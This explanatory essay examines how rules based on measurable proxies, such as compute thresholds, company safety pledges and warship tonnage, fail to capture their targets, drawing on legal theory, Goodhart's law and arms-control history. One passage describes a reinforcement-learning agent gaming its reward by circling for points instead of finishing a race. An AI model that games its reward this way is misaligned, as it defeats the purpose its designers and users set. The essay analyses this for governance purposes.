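# Measurable indicators as a basis for governing AI systems, and what they fail to capture

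## Indicators, targets and three meanings of intent

Much regulation controls one thing by measuring another. Bank supervisors cannot observe whether a bank would survive a bad year, so they require it to hold capital in proportion to its assets, weighted by risk. Legislators cannot directly observe how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) model is either, so some laws impose duties that depend on how much computation a developer used to train it. Such rules are old and often sensible, but lawyers, economists and computer scientists have all described how they go wrong, mostly using different terms.

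A speed limit is a simple example. A police officer told only to "ensure safe driving" would have to judge the driver, the road and the weather each time, and the driver could not know beforehand what the officer would decide. A limit of 55 miles per hour replaces that judgement with a radar reading. Safe driving is the *target*, the property that the rule-maker wants to control. Speed is the *indicator*, an observable quantity or fact to which a rule attaches a consequence, and 55 is the *threshold*, the value of the indicator at which a duty begins. Speed is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for a target that it does not fully determine. A sober driver on an empty road may be safe at 65, and a drunk one is dangerous at 40.

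In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991) compares who holds power under the same two instructions. An officer who enforces the speed limit decides little more than how fast the car was going, while one who must ensure safe driving also decides what counts as an offence. A threshold moves power from the people who apply a rule to the people who write it, which is a reason to want one even where the indicator is crude.

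### Rules that fit their purpose badly

A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a generalization about age and responsibility, and the generalization has exceptions. The rule is *over-inclusive* where it applies to cases outside its purpose, such as the careful fifteen-year-old, and *under-inclusive* where it misses cases within its purpose, such as the reckless adult. Schauer considers this misfit part of having a rule. An official who waived the age limit for every mature fifteen-year-old would be applying the purpose directly and using the number as a rule of thumb. In Schauer's sense, people follow a rule only if they stick to it even when it gives the wrong answer. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing his book on the subject, summarises his position as holding that over- and under-inclusion raise the question of whether to keep or revise a rule without making it defective.

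Correcting the two kinds of misfit takes different amounts of authority. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a sign that reads "No dogs allowed". Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while turning away a bear widens it, and a person who widens the rule seems to claim more power than one who narrows it. He adds that this impression depends on which official mistakes one fears more. Still, the example suggests that, with any threshold, a regulator can usually excuse a harmless party above the line more easily than it can reach a dangerous party below it.

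The best-known example of a badly fitting rule is a hypothetical ban on vehicles in a public park, which the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed in 1958. He argued that the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as roller skates and toy automobiles. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller replied that nobody can apply even the core without knowing what the rule is for. He asked whether the ban would keep out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

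Half a century later, Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, pointed out that Fuller's example undercuts his own theory of language. The truck is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle, whatever the rule was for. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have seen any difficulty. This seems right, and it applies to indicators generally. The words or numbers in a rule cover certain cases regardless of the rule's purpose. When those cases differ from the ones the rule was meant to cover, someone has to decide whether to follow the text or the purpose.

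Whether a rule fits also depends on what one takes its purpose to be. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, considers two possible purposes for the ban on vehicles in the park. If the ban is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because many vehicles emit none. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand.

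### Three things called intent

Arguments about such rules often depend on "intent", a word with at least three meanings. One is the *rule's purpose*, which is what the rule-maker wanted to achieve, as opposed to what the text says. Fuller gives the example of a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train dozes off upright in his seat. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. If the statute was meant for people who use the station as a bedroom, it was meant for the man with the blanket. Using sleep as a proxy for that purpose would mean fining only the passenger. Applying the purpose directly also involves uncertainty because, as Schauer notes, the purpose a reasonable reader sees in a law is not the same as what its drafters had in mind.

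The governed party has intentions too. A *purpose test* is a legal test that depends on why someone did or held something. *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) compares two American drug laws. In Illinois, possessing cocaine with intent to sell was a distinct crime, and the prosecutor had to prove the intent. Florida used weight instead of intent, so anyone with more than 28 grams was guilty of trafficking, with or without evidence of a sale.

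Many people find this unjust, and courts have sometimes agreed. New York once banned the sale of magazines without covers, because a dishonest retailer could return the cover to the publisher for a refund and sell the rest. In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because it presumed dishonesty instead of requiring proof. Schauer and Zeckhauser defend such laws, arguing in part that the purpose test relies on the same inference. Under that test, an Illinois jury could infer intent to sell from a large quantity of cocaine, so the quantity could still affect the verdict, though less openly.

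They concede that a proxy adds a source of error. Suppose that 99 per cent of people who sell coverless magazines are cheating, and that courts convict when they are 99 per cent sure that the sale took place. The chance that a convicted seller did nothing really wrong is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2 per cent, against 1 per cent for a crime such as burglary, where the act itself is the wrong. They reply that the innocent seller knew about the ban and could have obeyed it. This is a good reply where the rule is public and easy to obey, but a weaker one where staying below the threshold means giving up something valuable and harmless.

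A party's *stated intention*, meaning what it says it will do or is trying to do, is observable, unlike the intention itself. A regulator could attach consequences to it, but it would then be another proxy, and the governed party could change its value just by changing what it says.

A third meaning of intent is the aims of an AI system itself, which are separate from the intentions of the people who built it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how researchers at OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded points because these were easier to reward than placing well. The program learned to drive in tight circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats, sometimes catching fire, and never finishing the course. An "aim" here can mean the goal that best describes what the system does,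 which for the boat was points, without implying anything like a human wish. A rule that replaces an AI system's aims with a proxy attaches its consequences to something observable, such as the system's behaviour in an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

A single AI law can involve all three kinds of intent, but evidence about one kind is little help in determining the others. The developers of the boat program had ordinary intentions.

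### Governance misspecification

AI researchers describe the boat's failure as a gap between specifications. The ideal specification is what the designers want (win the race), the design specification is what they build in (collect points), and the revealed specification is what the finished system does (circle and crash). The Institute for Law and AI's article applies this scheme to law. A rule's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, the legal text with its proxies to the design specification, and the rule as officials interpret and enforce it to the revealed specification. *Governance misspecification* occurs when a legal rule relies on proxy terms or metrics that fail to serve its purpose.

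The article allows that a well-made rule may be somewhat over- or under-inclusive, as a speed limit is, so misspecification is a matter of degree. Most of its examples are clear cases. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put royalties on digital recording equipment but left recordings on computer hard drives outside its definitions. A federal appeals court found that the Act did not apply to an early MP3 player, and the law was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

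A threshold can also work at first and become less useful over time. In 1991 US export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The controls were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 figure. By the late 1990s anyone could link commercially available machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine was no longer a good indicator of what its buyer could do. The government kept using this measure in its controls until 2006.

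### What Goodhart's law says

Faster chips would have gradually made that threshold obsolete even if no buyer had tried to get around it. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for a different problem, in which using an indicator to control something makes the indicator unreliable. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation, and each was guided by the measure of the money supply that had until then tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in *Goodhart's law* (2018), recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control purposes. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation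 and no deeper theory.

His explanation is that a new form of control changes the behaviour of the people under it, who now have a reason to hit the number. He adds the less familiar point that the authorities who set the number want to show success, so they may be lenient about manipulation they can see.

Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities, where "target" means a number that somebody has to hit. Read literally, the sentence is false. The writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, offers the thermostat as a counterexample. It measures a room's temperature and holds it at a set value, and the temperature remains an excellent measure of what the thermostat controls. Goodhart's own wording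 concerns a *regularity*, a correlation between two things. When the indicator and the target are the same thing, there is no correlation to collapse. Goodhart can hardly have opposed numerical goals as such, since he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, as Davies notes in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*.

Davies concludes that one should target what one cares about rather than its correlates. This is sound advice for room temperature, but it is often no help with the danger of an unused weapon or a hostile plan, because the harm has happened by the time the target can be observed. Where indirect measures are unavoidable, he favours using several at once, replacing them regularly, and having them trigger a closer look rather than a heavy penalty.

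### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its target once people use the proxy for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds, which often occur together.

The *regressional* kind arises from selection alone. If an indicator equals the target plus random noise, selecting cases with high readings also selects for high noise. Suppose an inspector tests 120 factories for hazard, using a test that is equally likely to read ten points low, correctly or ten points high.

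| True hazard | Factories | Reading 10 low | Reading correct | Reading 10 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81 | 27 at 40 | 27 at 50 | 27 at 60 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 at 50 | 10 at 60 | 10 at 70 |
| 70 | 9 | 3 at 60 | 3 at 70 | 3 at 80 |

A threshold of 70 selects sixteen factories. Their average reading is about 72, but their average true hazard is about 64. Ten of the sixteen have a true hazard of 60, and the threshold misses three of the nine worst factories, which have readings of 60. The selected factories' readings are too high on average even though nobody manipulated the test, because moderately hazardous factories outnumber very hazardous ones and so produce many of the high readings. With a threshold of 80, only three factories remain, and the test overstates the hazard of each by ten points. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. The measure is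 still useful, because the sixteen factories selected at 70 are well above the average hazard for all 120, which is 54.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Causal* failure comes from the regulator's own intervention. For example, someone who picks a site for its wind speed and then crowds it with windmills changes the wind. *Adversarial* failure comes from other people pursuing their own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

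Only the adversarial kind involves *gaming*, which means changing the indicator's value without changing the target in the way the rule intends. An indicator and its target can diverge while every party acts in good faith, so divergence is not in itself evidence of cheating. Some indicators are easier to game than others. Schauer and Zeckhauser consider fining factories for broken windows, on the theory that careless owners neglect both their windows and their workers' safety. The two kinds of neglect may be strongly correlated, but neither causes the other, so an owner can replace the glass and leave the machines as dangerous as before.

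The effect of gaming on predictions can sometimes be corrected. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a scoring formula, knowing that the people it scores will distort their data at some cost. If the formula gives two points for each unit of some characteristic, and faking *a* units costs 2*a*², everyone fakes half a unit, which gains one point and costs half a point. The statistician can foresee this and subtract one point from every score, which makes the predictions as good as they would be with honest data. People keep faking because anyone who stopped would score one point lower, so they still bear the cost but no longer gain an advantage. The correction also requires the statistician to know the cost of manipulation, which a government hiding a weapons programme would not disclose.

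### Whether the test measures the right thing

Davies's other example of a measure that stays reliable when it becomes a goal is the number of smallpox cases during an eradication campaign. A reader of his post objected that officials can count only the cases that doctors detect and report. Officials could lower that number by testing less.

The objection concerns what psychologists call *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Goodhart effects set in once people use a measure for control, but a test can lack construct validity before anyone has a reason to game it. A virology exam may measure how well candidates remember textbooks when the examiner wants to know whether they could grow a virus. Davies says that complaints about "teaching to the test" are usually complaints about a test of the wrong thing. In the factory example, the readings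 scattered around the true hazard, so an inspector who averaged many tests of each factory would come close to it. Averaging would not have corrected a test that actually measured the age of the machinery, because it would only have produced a more precise figure for age.

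## AI companies' stated intentions and the argument for observable signals

A government that cannot measure danger well can ask companies what they intend to do about it. The American government did this in 2023 with the developers of the most capable AI models, as did the British and South Korean governments in 2024. They collected public promises, which carried no penalty if broken, and so used stated intentions as an indicator of careful conduct.

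### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

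*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

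These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to explain how. Some high scores also mean little. Several companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and pictures because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. For nearly half of the items, an outsider could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises, so the study does not show that they broke them.

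Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the signatories committed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported at the time that all sixteen also said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

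Publication is easy to check. That summit took place in February 2025, and in November eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies that December. Nine included conditions for halting deployment. Eight included conditions for halting development, so fewer than half of the companies that had promised not to build an intolerably risky model had stated when they would stop development.

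### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised that if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, the company would first have stronger safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if those safeguards were not in place and even temporary measures proved inadequate, the company would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable ability until its security was good enough.

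Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception in the original policy covered only an "extreme emergency".

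On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can make such a case and it has not matched them.

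The new policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year and the public version omits important information.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The company added that governments had moved slowly and that one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It argued that if a careful developer paused while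 others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, to its great disadvantage, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed it. Karnofsky does not think that the company made unreasonable calls, but the measurements left plenty of room for judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level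 researcher. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 dropped that threshold. A Goodhart effect is likely where a company grades itself on a subjective test that it has strong reasons to pass, though none of this shows that Anthropic misreported a result.

Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent".

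Both critics complain that Anthropic gained trust by promising to pause and ought to lose some by withdrawing that promise. Neither wanted the company to pause merely because it had once said it would, and Habryka called the old policy unworkable. Williams and Freund are more favourable on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

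The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) as companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. After reviewing public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet its expert panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies it assessed, a C+, which suggests that a company can weaken its promises and still be more careful than its competitors.

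### The argument for signals, premise by premise

Experience like this makes it tempting to ignore what companies say and regulate by what others can observe. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot observe an organisation's intentions.
2. Statements cost little, so honest and dishonest parties make the same ones.
3. Intentions can change faster than capabilities.
4. Someone who distrusts the speaker can still check a signal.

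Outsiders sometimes get evidence of a company's intentions from internal documents or former employees, but they cannot observe those intentions directly. A company may also have no single intention. Karnofsky recalls that people at Anthropic disagreed about what its "ASL-3" security standard was for. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought it required less. In May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Before that, an employee could have answered an outsider's question about the standard truthfully and still been wrong.

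The White House commitments support the claim that statements are easy to make. Two companies that had made the same promises scored 83 and 13 per cent, so a signature revealed very little. A company takes on more when its statement is specific enough for someone to notice a failure. Karnofsky credits the Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which involved many departments and sometimes annoyed customers. He doubts that the company would have achieved this without something like the policy.

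The premise that intentions change faster than capabilities fits warships better than AI. A government can change its mind in a week but needs years to build a navy. Anthropic does revise its policy quickly. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in under three years and the fifth since late February. Some of these revisions were clarifications, and one strengthened outside review. But over the same period, AI models went from answering questions in a chat window to writing and running software by themselves, and it was hard to keep the tests up to date. After a year, a measurement of what a company's models can do may be no more reliable than a promise the company made.

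Whether a distrustful outsider can check a signal depends on access. Anyone can see that Anthropic has published a Risk Report, but few people can tell whether it is accurate. A signal can also be easy to check but uninformative. For example, Anthropic's Roadmap included a goal to launch ambitious research projects on security. The company had launched them by April 2026, but that is weak evidence that its models had become harder to steal.

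Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a higher standard for companies that claim they can stop a dangerous system. They ask for a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has either used or tested under independent observation. Without such a test, they write, the authority to stop is "a claim, not a fact". They report that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This access would make many claims checkable, but when the commitment was announced, it was still a stated intention itself.

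### What a signal has to cost

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when a signal is informative. In its simplest example, employers cannot tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1. Education does not raise anyone's output, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If employers require 1½ units, qualifying costs a more productive worker ¾ and a less productive worker 1½, so only the more productive workers get the education. Any requirement between one and two units separates the groups, since everyone would meet a lower one and no one would meet a higher one.

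In general, a signal works only if it costs an honest party less than the benefit of being believed, and a dishonest party more. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to any AI company. Four possible signals, with invented costs, would then compare as follows.

| Signal | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a reckless company | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
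| A large gift to safety research | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Opening its records to inspectors | 4 | 15 | Only the careful company |
| Pausing while competitors continue | 12 | 16 | Neither |

An expensive gift doesn't show whether a company is careful or reckless, because it costs both kinds the same. Accepting inspection is an informative signal because a reckless company has more to hide. A pause would hurt a reckless company more than a careful one, but the losses would be too great for either if competitors carried on.

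A promise is harder to place in the table because the penalty comes later, and only if the company breaks the promise. Suppose the penalty for breaking a promise to pause is 20 in lost trust. A careful company that sees a 10 per cent chance of breaking the promise faces an expected penalty of 2, while a reckless company that sees a 90 per cent chance faces one of 18. Only the careful company promises, so the promise is informative. If the penalty falls to 5, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 4.5, and both companies promise, so the promise no longer distinguishes them. If the penalty stays at 20 but competition raises the careful company's chance of breaking the promise to 60 per cent, its expected penalty is 12 and it declines to promise.

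This helps explain the dispute over version 3.0, in which both sides can be right. Karnofsky argues in effect that competition would have made even a careful company break the promise. Critics who want Anthropic to lose trust for withdrawing it are trying to keep the penalty high, so that the next promise will be credible.

Companies do sometimes take stands that lose them business immediately. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. A company indifferent to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would have had less reason to refuse. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for this, and puts more hope in stands that companies take now than in those they say they will take later. The refusal is still weak evidence about whether Anthropic would pause, because pausing is a separate decision that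 would require giving up much more.

### Why intent still matters

None of these premises implies that intentions are unimportant. In a 1958 article on armaments and tension, the political scientist J. David Singer wrote that the threat one state perceives in another is the other's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. Suppose one neighbour has a capability of 8 and a hostile intent of 0.1, while another has a capability of 2 and an intent of 0.9. The second is the greater threat, at 1.8 to the first's 0.8, but a rule that counts only weapons would rank the first higher.

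A defender of such a rule can answer that intent might rise to 1 at short notice, and the threats to plan for would then be 8 and 2, the same as the capabilities. This answer is strong where intentions are volatile and weapons are slow to build, but it treats a well-armed friend as a likely enemy. Applied to AI, the rule would place the same duties on a careful developer and a reckless one if their models were equally capable.

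### What stated intentions can do

A general statement of purpose can cover a danger that nobody thought to measure. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Within two months the company had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The company restricted its release, although no threshold in the policy required this. A regulator relying only on the policy's thresholds would have had no grounds to ask for the restriction, but one holding the company to its stated aim of preventing catastrophe could at least have raised the matter. The weakness of relying on that aim is that the company also decides what it requires.

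Published intentions also give others a standard to hold a company to. Critics could not have shown that Anthropic had retreated without the earlier text for comparison. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force inside the company came from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He expects the Roadmap's non-binding goals to work similarly, though he admits this is an open question.

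A legislature can also make a company's stated commitments enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and penalises those that do not. New York and Illinois have passed laws built around similar frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In Spence's terms, such a law raises the cost of breaking a promise, and a reckless company bears more of that cost because it is more likely to break the promise.

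However, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state cannot necessarily enforce the promises in its scaling policy. Companies' voluntary statements have also influenced what legislators ask for. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest bills resembling existing industry practice became law.

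## Counting warships and missiles, from 1922 to New START

Warships take years to build and are hard to hide, so they suited an early attempt to limit arms by counting them. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had large battleship programmes under way and could only guess at one another's plans. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty limited the tonnage of each country's navy and let each country decide what its navy was for.

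### Tons of warship

The treaty published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, so the ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage caps. Other warships, chiefly cruisers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a country could build.

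A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside. This equals the ship's own weight, so it changes with the ship's load. The treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, remarks that no ship was ever in this condition. The definition was a compromise that left out fuel because American ships had to carry enough to cross the Pacific. If fuel had counted, their designers would have had to give up guns or armour that an Italian ship in the Mediterranean could keep.

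The treaty's limits on capital ships did much of what its makers wanted. Signatories could not start a new one for ten years, with a few listed exceptions. A ship due for scrapping had to lose its guns, ammunition and range-finders, and either its engines or its side armour, within six months. Tonnage was also a fair proxy for a battleship's strength, because guns and armour are heavy. Each side had something to gain from the other's limit. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because the Americans would have to cut a fleet that threatened Japan.

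Competition moved to the types of ship whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. All five navies built "treaty cruisers" with 8-inch guns at or near the 10,000-ton ceiling, which became the standard size. The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons, which kept it out of the Japanese carrier total. A second treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, limited the three largest navies' total cruiser tonnage. It also redefined aircraft carriers to include any such ship "whatever its displacement".

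The London treaty divided cruisers into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had used up its allowance for cruisers with the larger guns, so it armed its new *Mogami* class with 6.1-inch guns in turrets that it could later exchange for 8-inch ones. It began exchanging them in 1939, after the treaties had lapsed. Japan also announced a displacement of 8,500 tons, well below the true figure, and Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limits.

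The *Ryūjō* and the interchangeable turrets were ways to exploit loopholes in the treaties' wording, which better drafting could close, as it did for small carriers. The false tonnage figures were lies about the indicator itself. A foreign naval attaché could estimate a cruiser's length from the quayside but could not weigh it, and neither treaty gave anyone the right to go aboard and check.

### The meaning of "in orbit"

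The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union was then developing the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, a missile that put its warhead on an orbital path and brought it down on a target before completing a full circuit of the Earth. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes "in orbit" to mean completing at least one full circuit, and so counts the system as outside the ban. The American government agreed at the time that the tests broke no rule, although the missile could approach the United States from directions that its early-warning radars did not cover.

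The article treats "in orbit" as a badly chosen proxy, which is right if the treaty was meant to prevent a nuclear attack from space without warning. But the wording fits well if the aim was to stop states from keeping bombs permanently overhead. Ordinary long-range missiles also pass through space, and neither government meant to give those up, so the drafters had to draw a line somewhere between a missile and a satellite. One advantage of using a completed orbit is that radar can confirm it.

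The United States extended its warning systems to detect such missiles, and in 1979 the two countries agreed to ban "fractional orbital missiles" by name. The 1967 treaty still applies to nuclear weapons placed in orbit. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that placing one in orbit would violate the treaty.

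### Launchers without warheads

By the late 1960s, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and radars, which the agreement called "national technical means". Both sides agreed not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide what they were building.

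The freeze stopped the digging of new silos, which the Soviet Union had been adding quickly. But a photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads its missile carries, and both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs lifts a small steerable platform that releases several warheads one after another, each in its own heat-resistant shell and aimed at a different target.

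At the start of 1970 the United States had 1,710 long-range ballistic missiles on land and at sea, each able to attack one target. Over the next eight years it replaced 550 of the land-based missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each, and 496 of the sea-based ones with Poseidons, which typically carried ten each.

| American missiles | Launchers | Separate targets, 1970 | Separate targets, 1978 |
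|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Replaced by Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Not replaced | 664 | 664 | 664 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The number of targets that American missiles could strike more than quadrupled without any additional launchers. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Its largest missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, and with 308 silos for missiles of that size, the country could deploy 3,080 warheads on SS-18s alone.

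The limits of satellite photography only partly explain the gap. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but it required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was unlikely to accept. The Soviet counter-proposal would have allowed testing, in which the Soviets had to catch up with the Americans. Neither government tried very hard to give up the technology, but both were willing to limit launchers, which they could also count.

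### Rules for counting what nobody could see

The SALT II treaty of 1979 based its count on flight tests rather than silos. Outsiders could not see how many warheads a deployed missile carried, but they could track a test flight and count the objects the missile released. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile. The type rule was deliberately broad enough to include some missiles without MIRVs. At the Soviet missile fields of Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, some single-warhead missiles stood in silos that resembled those for missiles with MIRVs, and Moscow agreed to count them all as having MIRVs.

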